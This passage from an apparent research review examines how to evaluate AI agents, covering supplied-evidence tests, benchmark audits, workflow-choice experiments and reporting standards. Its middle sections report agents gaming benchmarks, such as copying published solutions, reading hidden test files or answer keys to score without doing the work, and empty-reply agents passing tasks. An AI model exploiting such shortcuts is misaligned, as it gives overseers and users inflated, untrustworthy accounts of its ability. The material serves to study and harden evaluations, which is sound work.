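The cleanest way to find out whether evidence was the obstacle is to hand the model what another run gathered and see whether it does better. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks by itself and 45 when it starts with all the evidence it needs. If the extra evidence never does harm, then missing evidence explains only 5 of the 60 failures, or about 8%. In the other 55, the model had what it needed and still failed. If it had solved 85, missing evidence would explain 45 of the 60, or 75%. In general, when success rises from *s* to *t*,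 the share of failures that the evidence removes is

(*t* − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

The test works only if the supplied evidence is sufficient. With 100 tasks, a gain of five could also be luck.

Huo and colleagues' experiment, in which borrowed questions improved GPT-5's SQL, was a test of this kind on one model. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on seven models. They simulated organisms with 20 invented genes and broke each organism in one hidden way, for example by fixing a gene at high activity. An agent could run up to 31 experiments, raising or blocking genes and observing three traits. It then had to name the fault before it could try to restore the organism to health.

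A model can restore an organism to health without identifying its fault, because changing a different gene can compensate for the fault without removing it. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored all of them to health but scored only 55% for naming the fault. Across the seven models, 91% of the relevant sessions included an experiment that distinguished the true fault from a rival explanation, but the agents named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

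For each of 43 organisms, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same record of experiments, nearly always from an Opus 4.6 session. To help the models, they first named two possible faults, then also stated what result each fault would produce in every experiment. The table shows how often each model chose the right fault.

| Model | Own experiments | Supplied record | Record and two suspects | Record, suspects and predictions |
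|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 58% | 65% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 47% | 58% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 49% | 70% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 37% | 74% | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12% | 42% | 56% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16% | 51% | 51% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26% | 77% | 53% | 88% |

Sonnet 4.6 is close to the invented case. The supplied record removed only about 5% of its failures, so gathering evidence was evidently not its main difficulty. The record removed 31% of GPT-4o's failures and 69% of Qwen 3.5's, so many of those models' failures came from running uninformative experiments. The record was also tidier than a long conversation, which may account for some of the gains. Opus 4.6 was mostly rereading its own experiments, so its unchanged score shows only that rereading them didn't help.

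The last two columns help narrow down what went wrong. When the models had to choose between two suspected faults, several did barely better than guessing. When they were also given what each fault would predict, they were nearly always right. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the models can find and read a decisive result but can't work out what each suspected fault would have predicted. This fits most of the table, but not Qwen 3.5, which did much better when it was given no suspected faults than when it had to choose between two. A model that can name the right fault unaided should be able to pick it from a pair, so some of these scores probably depend on how the researchers asked the question.

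SafeActBench provides a similar comparison with newer models. On 100 one-action cases, three configurations judged a proposed action correctly 95% to 99% of the time when they had all the evidence, but completed only 28% to 52% of the same cases by themselves. In a fairer comparison, the agents judged a proposed action both times, and the only difference was whether they had to look up the evidence themselves. For most configurations, the gap shrank to between 5 and 13 points. Much of the original gap must therefore come from having to prepare the action, or from the rule that an agent fails if it skips a required check.

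Lin and colleagues also tested a harness that gathers evidence automatically in cases that require a chain of actions. On these chains, GLM-5.2 in ZCode rose from 12.1% to 58.0%, while Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code stayed at about 60%. The harness also checks the agent's plan for formal errors, so the evidence may not explain the whole gain. But on single actions, where the model still had to find the evidence itself, GLM-5.2 gained less than a percentage point. Finding evidence was probably the main problem on chains for GLM-5.2, but not for Opus 5.

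Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, including its reasoning as well as its evidence, and let them continue. One or two steps were enough to help agents build a machine-learning pipeline, but agents identifying unknown chemicals improved only when they received nearly the whole run. Giving agents the last steps of a failed run lowered their success at identifying chemicals to 12% or less, so agents seem to adopt the reasoning they are given, whether it is right or wrong.

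### What a trace can't prove

A trace is good evidence of what an agent had seen before it acted. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) removes facts from ordinary tool responses and returns them only if the agent sends a valid query to a separate tool. The trace then shows whether the agent never queried that tool, acted before querying it, or had the facts and acted wrongly.

A model can use a fact without mentioning it, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that the model didn't rely on it. An agent that reads a list of files and opens the right one has used the list, even if it never says so. Ríos-García and colleagues required a quotation for every link and told the labeling model to leave out any link it was unsure of, so evidence that a model used silently could easily be counted as ignored. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels they checked, but they couldn't see unmentioned links either.

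Mentioning a fact doesn't prove that a model used it either, since the model can cite it to support an answer it had already chosen. The strongest cases of a model failing to use information are those where it states the contrary evidence and then acts against it, as Sonnet 4.5 did with the ester. Wang and colleagues record these cases separately from those where no agent mentioned the evidence.

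In *FinRCA-Bench* (2026), a test of finding the root causes of financial problems, models were right almost as often without all the evidence (254 of 349 answers, or 73%) as with it (64 of 79, or 81%). *FinRCA-Bench* attributes 95 failures to incomplete evidence and only 15 to poor reasoning from sufficient evidence. Many of those 95 failures might have happened even with all the evidence, so these counts don't establish that finding evidence was the main obstacle.

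One remedy is to have agents keep a record of their beliefs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), the agent writes down how strongly it believes each hypothesis and ties every change to specific evidence. No hypothesis that started with a belief above 0.7 was ultimately rejected. The agent may have been confident only when it was right, or it may have been stubborn. It is impossible to tell which from the record, because the agent wrote the numbers itself.

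Changing the evidence is a better test of whether a model uses it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) alters the documents returned by an agent's Wikipedia searches and measures the effect on what the agent does next. If removing a document changes the answer, the agent was using it, whether or not it reported doing so.

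## Does a freer environment make scores less trustworthy?

An agent with a whole computer and the web can show how it plans a job, what it looks up and whether it uses what it finds, but it can also come across the answer. Every file, website and source of feedback that a designer opens to a model may let it score well without doing the intended work. For example, a model with a command line can sometimes read the answer key, which a model limited to fifteen shop functions can't do. The open tests that critics of fixed tools want could therefore produce less trustworthy scores than the tests they replace.

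### From an exposed answer to a misleading score

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 traces from 15 agentic benchmarks for this problem. They call a benchmark's protocol valid if a model needs the intended ability to earn the score. When a protocol fails, the set-up has normally exposed something the model should have had to work out, such as a published solution or a hidden test file. The model uses it and the scoring program gives credit for the result, so the score overstates the model's ability.

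If the model opens a hidden file but doesn't use it, the run doesn't count as misleading. But a score can mislead without the model exploiting anything, as when a scoring program gives full marks to an empty submission.

Where they could, the researchers measured the damage as a gap,

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended),

which is the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. If a run scores 0.9 with a leaked answer and 0.3 without it, *G* is 0.6. They had a suitable comparison for only five cases, with gaps from 0.447 to 1.00. The largest was an empty submission that got full marks. Two of the others came from another team's report, and one from a shortcut that the researchers had built themselves. The cases show how far a shortcut can inflate a score, but not how far it usually does.

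GPT-5.5 judged the evidence in each trace, and a program checked that the passages it cited existed. People also labeled 53 of the traces. GPT-5.5 flagged 31 of these as copied solutions, 29 of them correctly, but missed nine other copied solutions, so the audit probably undercounts copying.

| Benchmark | Traces audited | Traces with a supported finding | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 (67.0%) | Passing runs only |
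| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) | One per task |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 23 (21.7%) | Preselected as suspicious |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 14 (10.8%) | Preselected as suspicious |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 4 (9.5%) | Not preselected |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 85 | 8 (9.4%) | Preselected as suspicious |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | 9 (8.7%) | Not preselected |
| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 4 (7.7%) | Preselected as suspicious |
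| WildClawBench | 105 | 6 (5.7%) | Preselected as suspicious |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 5 (4.5%) | Not preselected |
| Hy-BrowseComp Pro | 300 | 3 (1.0%) | Not preselected |
| MLS-Bench Lite and four internal suites (two are versions of one) | 820 | 0 | Not preselected |

### What the high rates and the zeros mean

Frontier Science is a set of research problems from OpenAI. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 each made 480 attempts, and Shao and colleagues audited the 494 that passed. In most of these, the model had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. GPT-5.5's pass rate falls from 59% to 21% if we leave out the runs with misleading scores, and Kimi-k2.6's falls from 44% to 13%. These lower figures are rough, because some of the runs that copied might have passed anyway and the judge missed some copying. GPT-5.5 still leads, but by 7 points instead of 15.

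Whether this copying is a fault depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A scientist who found a problem already solved in print would be foolish to derive the solution again, so searching first is a good workflow decision. The score misleads only people who take it as evidence that the model can derive the solution itself. In Hy-BrowseComp Pro, an internal test of web research, only 3 of 300 traces had a supported finding, so web access evidently doesn't ruin a score when the task is to find the answer online.

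AutoLab's 66.7% is the share of tasks that contained a shortcut, whether or not the agent took it, so it doesn't measure how often agents cheated. In one task, the agent could read a folder containing the expected results but ignored them and wrote a genuine program. Of the 24 tasks counted, 19 had hidden material within the agent's reach or a weakness in the scoring process. One such weakness could force a score of zero whatever the agent did, so these faults don't always inflate scores.

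The samples from Terminal-Bench and WildClawBench and the three from SWE-bench contain only traces that already looked suspicious, so their rates, including the 21.7% for SWE-bench Verified, are probably higher than the rates for all runs.

The five tests with no findings are only partly reassuring. The smallest sample had 60 traces, and finding nothing in that many is still compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. Four of the five tests are internal, so outsiders can't easily check them. The fifth, MLS-Bench Lite, had no findings in 139 traces, but when the researchers deliberately looked for weaknesses in MLS-Bench tasks, they found three, which a more persistent model might also find.

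### An agent that does nothing

Narrow tests can fail just as badly. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran τ-bench on an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%. The empty agent passed tasks in which it should refuse a request, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, because leaving the database unchanged was enough. Taking tools away from the model would not fix this.

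The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is used to check whether an agent can pass a task only if it has the intended ability, and whether a pass means that the agent completed the task. Its developers applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults on the first point, seven had faults on the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

Some of these faults come from an open environment, but others don't. In SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance programming jobs, an agent could reach the benchmark's test files and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. KernelBench, by contrast, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 points because its tests varied too little, which would happen even if no model tried to cheat.

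Sierra has only partly repaired the τ-bench fault. Its March 2026 corrections tightened the scoring, but its announcement doesn't mention agents that do nothing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run still passes 5 of 115 retail tasks.

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, describes a newer scoring rule with a different problem. The software treats an empty reply as a technical fault, retries it up to three times and then leaves the run out of the average. This stops a silent agent from collecting passes, but it can raise a weak model's score by leaving out its failures. Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its 150 airline runs with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%. When the researchers counted empty and malformed replies as failures, it scored 28.7%.

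An agent that refused every request would avoid the rule because its replies wouldn't be empty. Nobody seems to have published scores for such an agent, or for the silent one, on the corrected airline tasks.

### Correct work that the grader rejects

The more freely a model can work, the more often it will find a correct solution that the task's author didn't expect. Suppose models X and Y both do 60% of their tasks correctly. X always uses the author's method, and the grader accepts all its correct work. Y uses another valid method for half of its correct solutions, and the grader rejects half of those. X scores 60%, but Y scores only 45% because it made choices that the open environment was supposed to allow.

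Terminal-Bench 2.0 had this problem even though its makers had reviewed the tasks, audited them with language models and tried to exploit them before release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, which produced version 2.1. In 16 of the 28, the instructions did not match the grading program. One program required a database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, but this requirement was not in the instructions. On five tasks, the pass rate rose from at most 15% to over 50% after the repairs, because the old grading programs had often rejected valid solutions.

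The repairs changed scores much more than rankings. Some of the 19 agents gained more than 10 points, but none moved more than three places, and the rank correlation between the original and repaired versions was 0.958. A buyer comparing two closely matched agents could still have picked the wrong one.

A fixed list of functions doesn't prevent the problem either. Yano and colleagues found faults in about a tenth of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. In some, the customer never says which payment card to use, but the answer key accepts only one, so even a competent agent can pass only by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5 of 18 runs on six faulty airline tasks. It succeeded in 14 of 18 on the repaired Japanese versions, even though it did worse in Japanese than in English on the unmodified airline tasks.

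Loosening the tests can create the opposite error, where incorrect work passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks with incorrect patches. A language model can judge unfamiliar approaches more flexibly than a fixed test, but then the score depends on the judge, as it did in the web-page task.

### Websites and software that change

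BrowseComp has models search the live web to answer a fixed set of questions. A question may become impossible if a page with an essential clue disappears, and it becomes easy if someone publishes the answer where a simple search can find it. The same questions may therefore be considerably harder or easier for a model tested a year later.

BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so every model searches the same material. Each model still writes its own queries and decides when to stop, but it can't go looking for a database or archive that the designers left out. On the real web, doing so is sometimes the best decision.

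OSWorld tests agents on ordinary desktop software. By 2025, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks (28%) that use the Chrome browser. Zhu, Jin and colleagues estimate that this lowered a leading agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

Command-line tasks also break over time when they download software or contact outside services. This affected 12 of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired. They removed the outside dependency where possible and otherwise pinned its version. All of these faults also broke the task author's own solution, so testers can catch them by rerunning that solution before each round of tests.

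### Longer runs and fewer repetitions

An agent that decides for itself what to check may take much longer, so the time limit can affect its score. More than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because time ran out. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, Google's coding harness. At the normal time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus-2, a harness made for the benchmark, than in Codex because it worked more slowly there. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank from 30 points to 5 for GPT-5.4 mini.

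Sierra reports that in τ-bench's banking domain, models did better when they could explore the documents through a terminal than when they had only semantic search, but they responded much faster with semantic search. Some models took nine times as long as others to reach similar accuracy, which a company with customers waiting would reasonably count against the slower models.

Cost also limits how often testers can repeat a run. One pass over τ-bench's 50 airline tasks cost $10.73 with DeepSeek V3 and $180.49 with Claude Opus 4.1 in the general-purpose harness that Kapoor and colleagues used. In that harness, OpenAI's older o4-mini, on its high setting, solved 18% of the tasks for $20.57. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* lists the same model at 56% for $11.36 in a plain function-calling harness.

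Running the test once leaves a lot of uncertainty in the score. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives an example score of 58% in the documentation for its version of the airline test, with a standard error of 7.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about 44% to 72%, which is wide enough to cover most differences between good models.

Repetition helps less than one might expect. With *n* tasks and *k* runs of each, the standard error is approximately

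√[(*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*],

where *B* is how much the chance of success varies between tasks and *W* is how much the results vary between runs of the same task. Repetition reduces only *W*'s part. If *B* and *W* were equal in the airline example, four runs of each task would lower the standard error from about 7 points to 5.5, and no number of repeats could bring it below 4.9. Spending the same 200 runs on 200 different tasks would lower it to about 3.5. But open-ended tasks are expensive to write as well as to run.

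The most open-ended tests are often too expensive to repeat. In Sierra's τ^τ-Bench, an agent has to build a complete customer-service agent for a client. Computing costs limited each configuration to one build for each of the 53 tasks, so nobody knows how much a second build would differ. To make the work gradable, the designers also put every policy fact in a document or in the simulated client's brief, and checked that the documents agreed with one another. Part of the job with real clients is noticing rules that contradict each other or that nobody has written down, and the benchmark doesn't test this.

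### Safeguards that leave the model its choices

An open environment makes scoring faults more likely and good grading harder, but it doesn't make the faults unavoidable. If the grader were perfect and the model couldn't access the hidden tests or answer keys, the silent agent would no longer pass, empty work would no longer get full marks, and valid solutions would no longer be rejected. The model would still have the same freedom to choose how to work.

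Long runs, high bills and changing websites would remain. Published answers would also still be a problem, because even a perfect grader of final answers can't distinguish a solution the model derived from one it copied. These problems come from the environment's freedom, and testers can reduce them only by spending more or by making the environment less open.

Several safeguards protect the score without telling the model how to work:

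- Testers can keep the hidden tests on a separate machine and run them only after the agent has finished. They can also use fresh inputs and check that a submission is valid before scoring it.
- Before release, designers can run a silent agent and one that refuses everything, then publish those scores beside the models' scores.
- When the right outcome is a refusal, the grader can require the agent to have looked up the facts that justify it, in any order, as SafeActBench does.
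- A simulated user can answer open questions without giving away the solution, as BIRD-Interact's two-stage user mostly did.

Published answers are harder to deal with. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from copying a published software fix, but also from reading the manual. Shao and colleagues recommend removing details that identify where a task came from, which leaves the rest of the web available. New tasks with no published solution would be even safer, but people would have to keep writing them.

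Automated audits can help with maintenance, but people still have to check the results. Buchanan and colleagues' audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 found 20 of the 28 tasks in the eventual repaired set and flagged 15 others. Testers also need to repeat such audits as models improve, because a new model may find a shortcut that older ones missed.

A freer environment can even make copying easier to detect. When a model finds a solution on the web, an auditor can see the search in its trace, whereas recalling the solution from training may leave no sign. In three of the 53 Frontier Science traces that people labeled, the model had apparently recalled the answer without using any tools, and Shao and colleagues had to treat those cases as outside the scope of their audit.

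## How could an experiment measure workflow choice separately from execution?

When a model chooses its own workflow and fails, the failure alone doesn't show whether the workflow was poor or the model carried out a good one badly. A tester can separate the two by running the same tasks again with a prescribed workflow. If the model usually succeeds with the prescribed workflow but fails with its own, execution isn't the main problem.

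Psychologists who study arithmetic already measure strategy choice separately from execution. *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems* (Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues, 2018) describes the choice/no-choice method, which Siegler and Lemaire developed. In the no-choice conditions, people solve every problem with one assigned strategy. In the choice condition, they pick from the same two or three strategies. Their no-choice results show how well they carry out each strategy, and comparing these with their choice results shows how well they choose.

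### The paired design

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model organizes software repairs. The tester writes several workflows that competent programmers use. One might reproduce the bug before editing anything, and another might look for the past change that introduced it. The model attempts every task under each workflow, and also with nothing but the goal. The model, harness, tools, budget and grader stay the same throughout. The loss from choice is then

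*L* = *S*(best prescribed) − *S*(free),

where *S* is the share of tasks the model solves. *S*(best prescribed) measures execution, because the model didn't choose the workflow, and *L* measures what the model loses by choosing for itself. Two models that both score 80% in free runs would no longer look alike if one scored 90% with the best workflow and the other stayed at 80%.

The prescribed workflows have to be sound, because any model's own choices would look good if the tester prescribed only poor workflows. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight variations of its plan. The standard plan helped the agent fix more bugs, but a poor plan did more harm than having no plan.

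### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose the results for the best workflow and the free runs are as follows:

| | Solved in the free run | Failed in the free run |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the prescribed workflow | 80 tasks | 50 tasks |
| Failed with the prescribed workflow | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |

The model solves 130 tasks (65%) with the prescribed workflow and 100 (50%) without it, so the loss from choice is 15 points. Only the 70 tasks with different outcomes affect this number. If *b* tasks succeed only when prescribed, *c* succeed only when free, and there are *n* tasks in all, the standard error is

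√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n* = √(50 + 20 − 30²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.040.

The 95% interval is therefore about 7 to 23 points. Using the same tasks for both kinds of run makes the estimate more precise. With the same two scores from separate sets of 200 tasks, the interval would be about 5 to 25.

Even the paired test could easily miss a smaller loss. If the outcomes differed on the same share of tasks, a tester would need about 1,100 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point loss.

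Some of the 70 differences would occur even if the workflow didn't matter, because a model can solve a task on one try and fail it on the next. Repeating the prescribed runs shows how often this happens. If a second prescribed run also solves about 20 tasks that the first one failed, luck may well explain the 20 tasks solved only in free runs.

### Instructions also convey knowledge

A free run lets the model do everything that a prescribed run requires, so the model's choices might seem to explain the whole loss. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that act as they go. Such an agent could write a complete plan first and then carry it out. With enough budget, its task is therefore never harder than planning in advance, so the paper attributes any shortfall to the agent rather than the environment.

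A prescribed workflow may also contain facts. The instruction "run the payment tests before editing" reveals that payment tests exist, so a model that fails without it may have lacked knowledge rather than judgment. The tester can put such facts in both the prompt with the workflow and the prompt without it, so that the second leaves out only the order of the steps.

The model may also never have thought of the workflow. To find out, the tester can add menu runs, in which the model reads a description of every workflow and picks one. The loss then splits into two parts:

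*L* = [*S*(best prescribed) − *S*(menu)] + [*S*(menu) − *S*(free)].

The first bracketed term measures how much the model loses by choosing badly from a list of workflows, and the second measures how much it loses by having to devise a workflow and follow it without help.

### Four planning modes

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, came close to running all three conditions. They built a separate harness for each of four planning modes:

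- **Predefined:** the model writes a complete plan and doesn't revise it.
- **Sequential:** the model revises the rest of its plan after each step.
- **Hierarchical:** the model divides the task into goals and smaller goals.
- **Search:** the model writes several plans and carries out each one from a fresh start, and a judge picks the best result.

The experiment ran every planning mode on every task, then asked the model to pick a mode from the task description alone. It also included a plain ReAct loop with no planning mode. The table covers simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and tasks on working copies of websites (WebArena).

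| Tasks and model | Best single mode | Mode the model picked | Plain ReAct | Loss from picking, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, DeepSeek-V4 | 91.8% | 72.1% | 44.0% | 19.7 |
| Household, Qwen3.6-35B | 79.6% | 66.7% | 53.5% | 12.9 |
| Household, Gemma-4-26B | 60.0% | 56.0% | 11.2% | 4.0 |
| Software, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.2% | 41.5% | 38.4% | 2.7 |
| Software, Qwen3.6-35B | 33.0% | 31.3% | 17.9% | 1.7 |
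| Software, Gemma-4-26B | 29.0% | 25.7% | 12.7% | 3.3 |
| Websites, DeepSeek-V4 | 58.0% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 12.0 |
| Websites, Qwen3.6-35B | 57.7% | 40.4% | 33.2% | 17.3 |
| Websites, Gemma-4-26B | 37.8% | 43.2% | 31.8% | −5.4 |

On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 scored 48 points lower with plain ReAct than with the best mode. About 20 of those points were lost by picking the wrong mode and 28 by working without a harness to enforce a mode. On the website tasks, nearly all of its 12.5-point loss came from picking the wrong mode, a difference that a single score from letting the model choose freely would not have shown.

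However, the budgets weren't equal. The search mode carried out more than three plans per task on average, while the hierarchical mode makes one attempt. On the household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 scored 20 points lower when it picked its own mode than when it used search, but only 12 points lower than with the hierarchical mode. Extra attempts don't explain all of search's advantage, since three plain ReAct runs with the same judge reached only 52.6%.

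Oota and colleagues also tested whether the models matched their choice of mode to the task. They shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, so that each mode was used as often as before but on random tasks. The real choices scored between 2.5 points lower and 0.9 points higher than the shuffled ones, and none of these differences was distinguishable from chance. The models evidently chose some modes more often than others, but there is no sign that they used the task description to decide when a different mode would work better.

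DeepSeek-V4 scored 72.1% on household tasks when it picked a mode without reasoning. When it reasoned before picking, it scored only 65.6%, but showing it examples of tasks with the mode that had worked raised that score to 81.2%.

### Pick the best workflow on other tasks

If a tester compares several workflows and calls the highest scorer the best, some of its lead will be luck. Suppose four workflows all succeed 60% of the time and the tester runs each on 200 tasks. Each measured score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the highest of four independent scores will on average be about 3.6 points too high. If the model also succeeds 60% of the time when it chooses its own workflow, it will appear to lose about 3.6 points by choosing. Running every workflow on the same tasks reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because the scores then tend to rise and fall together but still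 differ somewhat by chance.

An experiment should pick the best workflow on one set of tasks and measure the loss on another. Oota and colleagues used the same tasks for both. Reusing the tasks matters little where one workflow leads by many points, but it could account for part of the small losses on software repairs.

Picking the best workflow separately for each task makes this bias far worse. In the same example, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97% of the tasks. The model would seem to lose 37 points by choosing badly, even though all the workflows are equally good.

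The four planning modes produced a gap of this kind. Qwen3.6-35B solved 79.6% of the household tasks with search, the strongest mode, but at least one of the four modes solved 92.5%. Three attempts with search alone solved 94.0%, so repetition alone can explain the gap. The control isn't quite fair, because the 92.5% includes attempts with weaker modes, so matching the mode to the task could still have a modest benefit.

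The best workflow can also depend on the conditions of the test. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed controllers, which are programs that direct an agent's actions, on websites under normal conditions and under stress. In all 12 comparisons, the controller that did better under normal conditions did worse than the other under stress. A tester should therefore pick the workflow under the same conditions as the main test.

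### A loss of zero can hide poor choices

A free run can also beat every prescribed one, as Gemma-4-26B's choices did on the websites. This result contradicts Oota and colleagues' own statement that the models' choices trailed the best single mode in every case. The loss is then negative, and the tester should report it that way instead of rounding it up to zero. The model may have suited its approach to each task or been lucky. In fully free runs, it may also have used a workflow that the tester didn't think of. Caviola and colleagues mention the same criticism of the choice/no-choice method, that it can leave out the best strategy for a problem.

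A model can also have a loss of zero without good judgment. If two workflows each suit half the tasks, as in the earlier example, a model that picks between them at random scores as well as either one prescribed throughout. To detect this, the tester can sort the tasks into types beforehand and find the best workflow for each type on separate tasks. Compared with using those workflows, picking at random loses 25 points.

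Weak execution also makes the loss from letting a model choose its mode look small. On Mind2Web, another set of website tasks, Qwen3.6-35B solved 5.2% with the best mode prescribed and 3.4% with the modes it picked. The loss is only 1.8 percentage points, but that is about a third of the prescribed score. Comparing losses across models therefore makes sense only alongside their prescribed scores.

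An experiment could also count how often a model chooses the best workflow, regardless of how the run turns out. *Age-Related Differences of Individuals' Arithmetic Strategy Utilization* uses the no-choice condition to identify the fastest strategy, then measures what percentage of people use it when they can choose. For a language model, someone would have to classify the workflow in each free run by reading its trace, which is harder when the model mixes several workflows.

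### Did the model follow the workflow?

A prescribed run measures execution only if the model follows the tester's instructions. In one condition, Oota and colleagues had each model write a plan, then passed the plan as text to the plain ReAct loop. On the household, software and Mind2Web tasks, the models kept to the structure of their plans in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. On the household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

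These percentages are rough, because it is hard to say what counts as following a plan. Two people checked 100 of the runs, and they scored only 0.35 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The checking program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

A harness can enforce the order by giving the model one step at a time, but this doesn't guarantee that the model follows the steps. In three of the four modes, the prompt describes the step or plan as a hint that the model should ignore if the task needs something else. The harness's log shows the order in which it sent the steps, but not whether the model carried them out. Liu and colleagues found that periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations and improved success, so a tester could use reminders with or without enforcement.

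It is safer to keep every run in the main comparison, including those in which the model departed from the prescribed workflow, and to report the share of runs that followed it. Models may depart more often on hard tasks, so dropping those runs could make the workflow look more effective than it is.

### Change one thing at a time

Besides the order of steps, a benchmark can fix the tool interface and the information supplied. The same paired design works for these too, as long as the tester changes them separately.

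| Change to the free run | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe the order of steps | Tools and information | Loss from choosing the steps |
| Replace the command line with functions that allow the same operations | Open order, same information | Effect of the form of the tools |
| Replace the command line with a narrower list of functions | Open order, same information | Effect of removing possible plans, and of the form of the tools |
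| Supply the facts that the model would have to find | Open order, same tools | Loss from finding information, as in the supplied-evidence test |

BIRD-Interact's two protocols differed in several of these factors at once, so GPT-5's large gain is hard to explain. Changing one factor at a time avoids that problem but can miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. For example, a prescribed order might help only when the model also has to find its own information. To detect this, the tester would need all eight combinations of two orders, two interfaces and two levels of information. With each of 200 tasks run three times per combination, that is 4,800 runs per model, even with only one prescribed workflow.

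### Two kinds of task to include

A test of information requests needs tasks that the model can't solve by guessing. The tester can check this with blind runs, in which the model can't obtain the missing fact. The story puzzles passed this check, since all six models scored zero when they couldn't ask questions. Checking a single task takes many blind runs, because a model with a 45% chance of guessing the answer would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. A whole set is easier to check, because a handful of successes in 1,000 blind runs on 200 tasks would mean that guessing hardly affects the average. The tester should also confirm that the model can solve each task when given the missing fact.

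A test of workflow choice also needs some tasks where the usual workflow is wrong. Programmers normally reproduce a bug before they fix it. Suppose a bug appears only at the end of a six-hour job, the time limit is two hours, and the log already shows the faulty line. A model that always reproduces bugs first will run out of time, while one that takes the limit into account will read the log. On ordinary repairs, both models would start by reproducing the bug, but for different reasons.

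Liu and colleagues found that coding agents without a plan fall back on workflows they learned in training, which are often incomplete or poorly suited to the task. A tester who used only ordinary tasks could mistake this habit for judgment, while using only exceptions would reward a model that always avoids the usual workflow. The test should therefore mix the two without labeling them. The tester also has to block shortcuts to a high score in open environments, because a model that finds the answer key in a free run would seem to have chosen its workflow well.

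### Reporting standards

Most published proposals ask for better records instead of paired runs. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark designers should state what evidence the test collects, how that evidence becomes a score, and what claim the score supports. Designers should also describe the starting conditions, permitted actions, stopping rules and behavior of any simulated person. The paper calls for separate reports of what the agent achieved, how it worked and what risks it took. Many of the benchmarks it surveys record whole traces but use them only to decide whether the agent succeeded.

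They also recommend disturbing a run, for example by giving misleading feedback or making part of the system fail. This comes closer to testing a decision, because an agent that continues with a plan that can no longer work has failed to revise it. But an agent may revise its plan and still carry out the new one badly. A tester could separate these failures by telling the agent, in half of the runs, how to recover.

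*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) surveys 77 works on designing and improving agent workflows and proposes a minimum reporting protocol. It distinguishes between the reusable template a designer supplies, the workflow the system uses in a particular run, and the resulting trace. In a free run, the template may contain little more than a loop and some tools, so the model supplies most of the workflow.

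Their protocol has ten parts. It asks researchers to report the following, among other things:

- the tools, model settings and memory policy;
- how much of the workflow can change during a run, and what makes the run stop;
- the cost of developing the workflow, separately from the cost of running it;
- the number of retries, edits and failures, and why runs ended;
- the size and shape of the workflow and how much it varies between runs;
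- results under disturbances such as reworded requests, failed tools or a tight budget.

With these details, a reader can check whether a new workflow won because it was better organized or because it used more computing power or hidden retries. Such a report would reveal differences like Search's extra attempts in the four-mode experiment.

Neither proposal by itself can separate choice from execution. Even a complete record of one run doesn't show what the model would have done with another workflow. Researchers would still need the records for the paired design, to confirm that the two kinds of run differed only in who chose the steps.

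### MetaRoute-Bench

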